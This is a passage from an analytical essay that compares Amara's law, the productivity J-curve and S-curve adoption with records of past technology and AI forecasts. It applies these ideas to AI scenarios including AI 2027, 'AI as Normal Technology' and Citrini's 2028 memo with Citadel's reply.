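Firms that adopted AI earlier should also see gains earlier. McElheran and colleagues' results fit this, at least for the firms that survived. The same should be true of whole industries. American businesses in the information sector are much more likely to use AI than retailers, so their productivity growth should speed up earlier. The comparison should be between changes in each industry's growth, because information firms were improving faster than retailers long before they used AI. If growth in the industries that use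 AI heavily has not sped up relative to the others after several years, the J-curve will be hard to defend.

Supporters also need to give a date, but the lags in past cases vary too widely to settle one. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* says that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics. After the electric motor and the internal combustion engine appeared, productivity growth was slow for about 25 years, then doubled for a decade from 1915. The manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied were growing faster within about four years. If supporters allow AI anything from four to fifty years, their prediction can't be proved wrong until the 2070s.

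Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his doubts about new technology, that US nonfarm productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Productivity grew 2.1 percent a year up to mid-2026, so Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than about 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade. He will probably win, because that is below the rate of the weak years from 2007 to 2019.

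But the bet is about productivity, whatever its cause, so Brynjolfsson could win it mainly because of growth that came before most firms used AI. A better test would be total factor productivity in the industries that use AI most. If the gains from AI have begun to arrive, productivity in those industries should grow clearly faster in 2027 and 2028 than it did before 2022, and its growth should increase by more than in other industries.

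### How the J-curve differs from Amara's law

The J-curve is one explanation for both errors in Amara's law. People who expect a technology to raise productivity right away are overlooking the years of preparation it needs. If they then judge it by the official figures, they may give up on it just before the preparation starts to produce gains. For example, a factory owner in 1905 who had replaced a steam engine with one big motor could reasonably have found electricity disappointing.

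The J-curve adds an initial fall in measured productivity to Greenstein's explanation of the first error, in which friction only delays the gains. This makes the J-curve easier to refute than Amara's law, which requires only that results be worse than people hoped. There must be an actual decline among adopters, or at least slower growth than they would have had without the technology.

The two ideas also disagree about the later years. Amara's law holds that people expect too little in the long run, but in the J-curve model, official figures overstate efficiency growth once the hidden capital is in use, so anyone who trusts them may expect too much. The faster growth also ends once firms finish reorganising. American output per hour grew by 2.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2007. A forecast that extended that rate to 2019 would have been about 15 percent too high.

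## How past technology forecasts went wrong

If Amara's law is right, short-range forecasts of technology should mostly be too optimistic and long-range ones too pessimistic. A fair test needs dated forecasts that cover failed technologies as well as successful ones. Ideally, the same forecasters would predict the same technologies at both ranges. Otherwise short-range and long-range errors could differ simply because companies with something to sell made the short-range forecasts.

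The best-known studies meet only some of these conditions, and most of them measure accuracy rather than the direction of errors. If half of a forecaster's predictions are wrong, the wrong ones may all be too optimistic, or they may be split evenly between too optimistic and too pessimistic.

### A list from 1967

Herman Kahn, who had described both of the errors in Amara's law in the 1950s, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checks how many came true.

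*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades, and about 45 percent did. The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

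Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser checks this reading against the book's second list, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities of 17 to 83 percent, so they should have given each of the 100 likelier innovations a chance above 83 percent.

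Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic over a range of 33 years, where Amara's law predicts pessimism. But scoring a list of predicted technologies can hardly reveal pessimism, because it counts failed predictions, such as human hibernation, but not the important technologies that the list left out.

Accuracy also depended on the field. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He thinks forecasters could already see in 1967 that these technologies were steadily getting better and cheaper. The economist John Kay argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

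### Military and other professional forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. This gap resembles the one Albright found between computers and everything else.

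However, a forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had demonstrated a complete, tested system by 2020, even if no army had bought it. A technology that arrived in 1999 scored as well as one that arrived in 2019, so the scores don't show which forecasts were too cautious about timing. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they consider a serious limitation. The study could detect optimism, but it could detect pessimism only in the few negative forecasts, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms.

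In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined the timing of forecasts across many fields. As Kott and Perconti explain, a forecast succeeded if it missed the actual date by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Of forecasts for up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39 percent succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones. A technology that arrived much too early counted as a failure here but as a success for Kott and Perconti, so the two results are not directly comparable.

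The paper came out of work for the US Department of Defense. The project's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055 against later evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This counts against a general tendency to expect technology too soon, but it doesn't refute Amara's law, because the errors would also balance out if short-range forecasts were mostly too early and long-range ones mostly too late. Testing the law would require breaking down the errors by range, and according to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues left out forecasts for more than 20 years ahead.

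The study also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The research firm Gartner sells analysis based on a pattern much like Amara's. Its "hype cycle", which dates from 1995, is a curve on which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a trough of disappointment and then partly recover as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner places technologies on this curve every year and estimates how long each will take to reach mainstream use.

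In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's hype cycle placements for three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it) with the number of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found results that did not match the company's reports.

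These tests are a good reason not to treat the hype cycle as a law, but they reveal little about whether forecasts were too high or too low. News articles and searches measure attention, and a technology may get a lot of attention from people who expect it to fail. A better test would compare Gartner's estimates of the time to mainstream use with what happened.

### Early AI forecasts

In a separate study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old forecasts about AI and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine intelligent enough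 to do this in 1994, give or take ten years.

These forecasts were about what AI could do, so the delay came from researchers underestimating the problem, not from slow customers or cautious regulators. Some thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the essence of human intelligence.

But Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how optimistic early AI researchers were. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky denied having said it.

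In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. The boldest quotations from the time fit the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects, whether or not most researchers made that mistake.

### Self-driving cars and radiologists

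In 2015 Gartner expected self-driving cars to become mainstream in five to ten years, but a year later it changed this to more than ten, as Analytics India Magazine reported. The first estimate was too early, though the second may still be right. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By 2026 even Waymo, the leading American service, had only thousands of cars.

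*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how much human help self-driving cars still need. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they asked remote staff for confirmation so often that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Self-driving cars were therefore late partly because the technology could not yet do everything companies had promised.

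The gap between test results and use is clearer in radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI systems have since become very good at finding particular problems in scans. Yet the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

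On 1 January 2018, Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He has reviewed them every year since and plans to continue until 2050. In his latest review, he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. He judges the predictions himself, and in many of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is safe for a sceptic because it stays correct however late the event is.

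Brooks has also been too pessimistic. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, and he says he did not foresee that growth. In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Almost three years later, spending on AI is far higher. He did better when he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on an already published paper. Large language models fit that description, though Brooks admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

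### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have often underestimated how capable AI would become in recent years. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. AI reached 50 percent in June 2022, and the best systems were above 90 percent by June 2025. The forecasts were too low at both one year and four years, whereas under Amara's law the one-year forecast should have been too high.

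A larger survey tested 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited the participants mainly through X and its newsletter, and they were more bullish than the general public. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
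|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

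The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score was already above the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. People who answered later could take it into account.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which measures adoption rather than capability. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

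The AI 2027 scenario made a similar, though much smaller, forecasting error. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace in the forecasters' published graph, but that graph contained an error. The actual pace was 1.04 times that of their model's central path.

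Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. She had been too optimistic about most test scores, but expected only about $17 billion in revenue. She then published forecasts for 2026 in a post dated 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She saw a 20 percent chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes.

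Cotra later explained that METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours, and that she had raised that figure in case the recent, faster trend continued. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, its average since 2019, from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it would reach 20 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 109 days, the pace METR had measured since 2024, it would reach 62 hours by then.

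About five weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published a very uncertain estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. The model had also solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. On 5 March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

She may then have corrected too far. The Information reported in November that the best systems can now do tasks that take people about a working week. If so, the horizon is near 40 hours, the upper end of her January range. A forecast can miss by many hours and still be only a few months off, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows from 24 to 40 hours in less than three months.

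### Short and long run, or capability and deployment

The long-range forecasts of 1967 were mostly too optimistic, and recent one-year forecasts of AI were often too pessimistic. Both errors contradict Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Self-driving cars fit the first half of the law, but it is too early to say whether they will fit the second.

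Brooks instead separates research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy. He thinks that each moves at its own speed, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all of them. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) supports this. It compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that the predictions were less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technical changes themselves.

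This is a better guide than Amara's law to which forecasts will be wrong, but it doesn't tell us in which direction. The chess forecast, which was about capability, was thirty years too early. Forecasts of deployment have erred in both directions, even within one industry. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) report that systems for integrating American factories fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while in the 1990s the internet spread much faster than forecasters expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds that the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their promoters. Solar power and AI revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected.

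How fast a product spreads may depend on how many other people have to change what they do first. Someone can subscribe to a chatbot in a minute and ignore its bad answers. A robotaxi company needs permits, depots and remote staff, and one bad mistake can stop the whole service, as happened at General Motors' Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. Falcon 9 is a physical product that spread quickly, but SpaceX was its own customer for about half the launches. By this reasoning, AI that people can use alone should spread sooner than AI that needs hospitals, courts or road authorities to change their rules.

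This explanation comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on new forecasts. The second half of Amara's law will take longer to test. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so nobody can yet score a twenty-year forecast of its effects.

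## What each view implies for imagined AI transitions

Anyone who writes a scenario of AI's future has to assume some growth curve, and the choice greatly changes the scenario after the first few years.

### Four stories at one, five and fifteen years

Suppose AI does one unit of work in the economy today. The table follows that amount under invented assumptions, one set for each view.

| Story | Assumption | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 15 |
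|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | Doubles every year | 2 | 32 | 32,768 |
| Surge and plateau | Starts the same way, with a ceiling of 20 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Disappointing start, deep change later | Doubles every two years, while people expect 10 more each year | 1.4 (expected 11) | 5.7 (expected 51) | 181 (expected 151) |
| Short explosion | First doubling takes a year, and each later one 10 percent less time than the last | 2 | 96 | Infinite from year 10 |

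If the amount of work AI does doubles every year, each year adds as much as AI was already doing when the year began. A bookkeeper might hand over her invoices to AI in year 1 and most of her present job by year 5, and she would have to keep changing what she does after that.

If AI work plateaus, a worker would have to retrain only once. AI work would reach 87 percent of its ceiling by year 7, so a course designed then would still be useful in year 15.

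In an imagined transition that follows Amara's law, an employer buys an AI system, gets much less from it than the salesman promised and perhaps cancels the contract. Fifteen years later, AI does more than even the early enthusiasts expected.

In the explosive story, year 5 is busy but recognizable. The amount of AI work then rises from 96 units to almost 4 million by year 9. Something has to stop this growth before year 10, but the formula doesn't show what would stop it or how high the curve would get first.

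After one year, three of the four stories are almost identical, so the bookkeeper can't tell from what she sees in her office which one she is in.

### AI 2027 and its shrinking doubling times

The best-known story of a short explosion is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, meaning that it far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for one so detailed. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but his median was already later than 2027 by the time they published.

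The companion forecast uses METR's time horizons. In its fastest-growing case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal criticized this model in 2025, arguing that there was too little evidence for such a curve. Its dates also depend little on how capable AI is at the start. AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon would reach a horizon of one month of work in about 28 months. AI that starts with a one-second horizon, 900 times shorter, would take 39 months. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the lower starting point would add almost four years instead of eleven months. The forecast therefore comes mostly from the assumption that doubling times shrink, not from the measurements.

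The forecast dates have since moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

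In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also relied less on time horizons, because people disagreed about how much the doubling time should shrink and which horizon would amount to full automation. It now preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, it extrapolated the uplift minus 1.

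Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If growth is a plain exponential, coding would be fully automated in spring 2028.

The full version of the model includes an S-curve, because the share of coding tasks that AI has automated follows a logistic curve. If AI did its share of the tasks instantly, programmers would speed up by a factor of

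1 / (1 − share automated)

Going from 90 to 95 percent automated would double their speed, so the speed-up can keep accelerating while the automated share flattens, as long as the share's ceiling is at least 100 percent. The authors put the ceiling above 100 percent because they think AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) last revised their forecast on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar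 work before 2028.

This forecast no longer depends on shrinking doubling times. Lifland and colleagues made a straight-line projection of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running. Even with no further acceleration, this gave a date before the end of 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027.

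The new evidence is the weak point, because METR's estimate is rough and outsiders can't check most of it. The authors' model also failed to predict the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4 percent chance. The authors have not settled why the model was wrong, which is a good reason to be careful with its new dates.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027. They distinguished inventing AI methods from building useful products and from diffusion, which can go only as fast as people, firms and laws change. They therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the methods improved quickly.

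In September 2026, Narayanan applied similar reasoning to AI research. Anthropic had published a chart of how far it had automated its research and development tasks, and some people took it as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. In a note on the Substack account aisnakeoil, he replied that they were running six things together:

1. People delegate tasks to AI.
2. AI does those tasks without help.
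3. AI runs the whole process.
4. Progress gets faster.
5. AI improves itself recursively.
6. An intelligence explosion follows.

Each of these can happen without the next. Narayanan's main example is software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also thinks researchers who all use similar AI systems will have similar ideas, so each could produce more while the field discovers less.

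Narayanan expects people to hand over any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to describe. If that remaining work took up a fifth of a research team's time, the formula above would limit the speed-up to fivefold, however capable the AI became. Narayanan and AI 2027 therefore disagree about how high the S-curve's ceiling is. AI that could automate 80 percent of research would be a useful tool, but people would still limit the pace until it could automate all of it.

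METR's estimate, published a month later, is evidence against him on the fourth step, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks, but it doesn't settle the last two steps. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got a date in late 2027 for replacing human researchers. Their extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as steadily as the earlier ones were.

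### Citrini's memo

On 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, written with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. It covers the whole economy and takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the memo, companies begin replacing office workers with AI in early 2026. Profits rise, and the companies put the savings into more AI, which lets them cut more jobs. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. Well-paid workers who lose their jobs stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because customers use AI to write their own programs. Output still looks healthy for a while, but the money goes to the owners of computing power instead of to shoppers,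 and the memo calls this "Ghost GDP".

On the Monday after the memo was published, shares of American Express fell by 7.2 percent and those of the delivery company DoorDash by 6.6 percent, while the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent. The memo mentions both companies. These figures come from a post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes two economists who criticized the memo. Tyler Cowen thought that very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics, and Noah Smith called it a scary bedtime story.

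### Citadel's reply

Citadel Securities (2026) answered within days with a report by Frank Flight. He first noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. He then accused commentators of confusing the technology with its use, writing that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." AI might help to improve itself, he argued, but firms would still adopt it along an S-curve, slowed by regulation and the cost of reorganizing.

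He added that computing would get more expensive if firms tried to automate everything at once, and that firms would stop replacing people once an AI cost more than a worker. This would slow automation, but perhaps not by much. In the memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces a product manager who earns $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The agent would have to become 75 times as expensive to cost as much as the manager.

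Flight's other main argument was that output can't boom while total spending collapses, because everything an economy produces and sells is bought by somebody. If wages fall during a boom, investment, government spending, exports or shareholders' spending must rise. He concluded that a lasting slump would require faster adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power.

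The accounting is right, but it rules out less than Flight suggests. Output could boom first, while companies build data centres, and slump later. Total spending can also hold up while workers do badly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, mentions the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated.

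Unemployment could also reach 10.2 percent without AI replacing nearly everyone. The rate was 4.28 percent when Flight wrote, so about one worker in sixteen would have to lose a job and not find another. The US rate reached 10 percent in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI.

The memo is weakest on what governments would do. Commenters on LessWrong asked why the US Federal Reserve couldn't create money and send it to households, since the government had made similar payments during the pandemic. Another commenter answered that the Fed could but might not, and that investors should worry about even a 5 percent chance of failure. That is a reasonable defence of the memo as a warning about an unlikely disaster, but not as a forecast.

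Both firms had something to gain from attention, though that doesn't show which was right. Citrini sells investment research by subscription, and a memo that moves share prices is good advertising. Shah runs a technology company, Littlebird, which employs software engineers, as eFinancialCareers reported. Citadel Securities makes money by trading with investors. It wrote its reply for professional clients and included a notice that the reply was not investment research.

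### How steep an S-curve can be

Citrini's scenario could come true even if AI adoption follows an S-curve, because some S-curves are very steep. About a quarter of American firms use AI. If they follow Fisher and Pry's curve, the ratio of users to non-users has to rise from 1/3 to 9, or 27-fold, for the share to get from 25 to 90 percent:

years needed = ln 27 / r ≈ 3.3 / r

The table applies this to two invented values of r and to three replacements from the past.

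| Case | r | Years from 25 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-hearth furnaces in American steelmaking | 0.10 | 32 |
| Slow adoption of AI | 0.3 | 11 |
| Detergent replacing soap | 0.49 | 7 |
| Fast adoption of AI | 1 | 3.3 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.1 | 3 |

Firms could take three years or more than thirty, and the result would be an S-curve either way. The shape alone doesn't determine the speed, so Flight needed a separate number for it.

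According to Census Bureau figures, the share of firms using AI rose from about 17 percent in December 2025 to about 25 percent a year later, which gives a rough r of 0.49, the same as for detergent. At that rate, about 41 percent of firms would use AI in June 2028, the date of Citrini's memo, and 90 percent would in 2033. To rise from the December 2025 level to 90 percent by June 2028, r would have had to be about 1.5, well above the rate for corn in Iowa.

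The data support Flight's conclusion better than his argument does. But they don't rule out Citrini's scenario, because large firms adopt AI first and employ many of the office workers. If these firms used AI to replace one worker in sixteen, it wouldn't matter that most small firms had never tried it. Depth of use therefore matters more than the number of users. Flight's evidence on depth is out of date, because daily use has since doubled in Gallup's surveys, though daily use is still far short of replacement.

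### One transition with three curves

Suppose AI capability doubles every year and adoption by firms follows a logistic curve with a growth rate, r, of 0.5. Each firm needs four years to reorganize, after which its output per worker is 20 percent higher. These figures are invented, except for the starting share of firms using AI and the rough value of r.

| Year | Capability | Firms using AI | Gain in output per worker |
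|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 32 | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98% | 17% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.8% | 20% |

Someone who used the capability curve to forecast everything would expect the economy to be transformed by year 5, when output per worker is only 7 percent higher. Citrini's memo comes close to this mistake. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, a reply to the memo from the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, objects that a system that sometimes succeeds on tests is far from one that has replaced a workforce, and that the memo skips most of the steps between the two.

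The opposite mistake is to judge AI's capability by its economic gains. An economist who sees a gain of 1.4 percent in year 1 could easily conclude that AI barely works. After year 10 the gains are nearly complete and growth returns to normal, which might look like proof that AI has stopped improving, even though its capability is still doubling every year.

Using the adoption curve to predict the payoff gets the timing wrong. Adoption rises fastest a little after year 2, but output per worker rises fastest a little after year 6, when the largest group of firms finishes reorganizing. Flight wrote that workers' risk of losing their jobs declines as adoption slows. But if firms cut jobs when they reorganize, most of the cuts in this example would come after adoption had begun to slow.

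The example fixes each firm's gain at 20 percent. If better AI kept giving firms more to automate, the last column would not have that limit, and the dispute would again be about how much work only people can do.

Slow adoption is also a much weaker objection to AI 2027 than to Citrini's memo, because the explosion in AI 2027 can start with only a few AI companies using their own systems. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these companies probably wouldn't release many new models during the explosion, because they would rather use their resources to speed it up. The public could then see modest products and slow adoption until shortly before superintelligence arrived. The speed of adoption would matter afterwards, when the new systems had to deal with factories, hospitals and courts built for people.

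### Why technologists and economists still disagree

The two sides are partly talking about different curves, with technologists predicting capability and economists predicting payoff. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the dispute to bottlenecks. He discusses a model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the tasks hardest to automate hold back the rest. In their results, output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100.

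But the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 5 percent and the median expert 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

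The organizers tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

The essay attributes this to weak arguments. Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who already doubted explosive growth can reasonably go on doubting it. People fall back on their starting beliefs, which they formed over a lifetime from evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

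Suppose the experts and the superforecasters both see new evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The experts should move from 25 to 50 percent, but the superforecasters only from 2.5 to about 7 percent. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, yet they would be further apart in percentage points than before. To reach 50 percent, the superforecasters would need evidence that is 39 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

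Reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic look much like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists people who changed their forecasts because of it, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he also found many sceptics. A single estimate from one company, with most of the evidence redacted, is probably enough to change the forecast of someone who already thought an explosion fairly likely, but not of someone who gave it a 2.5 percent chance.
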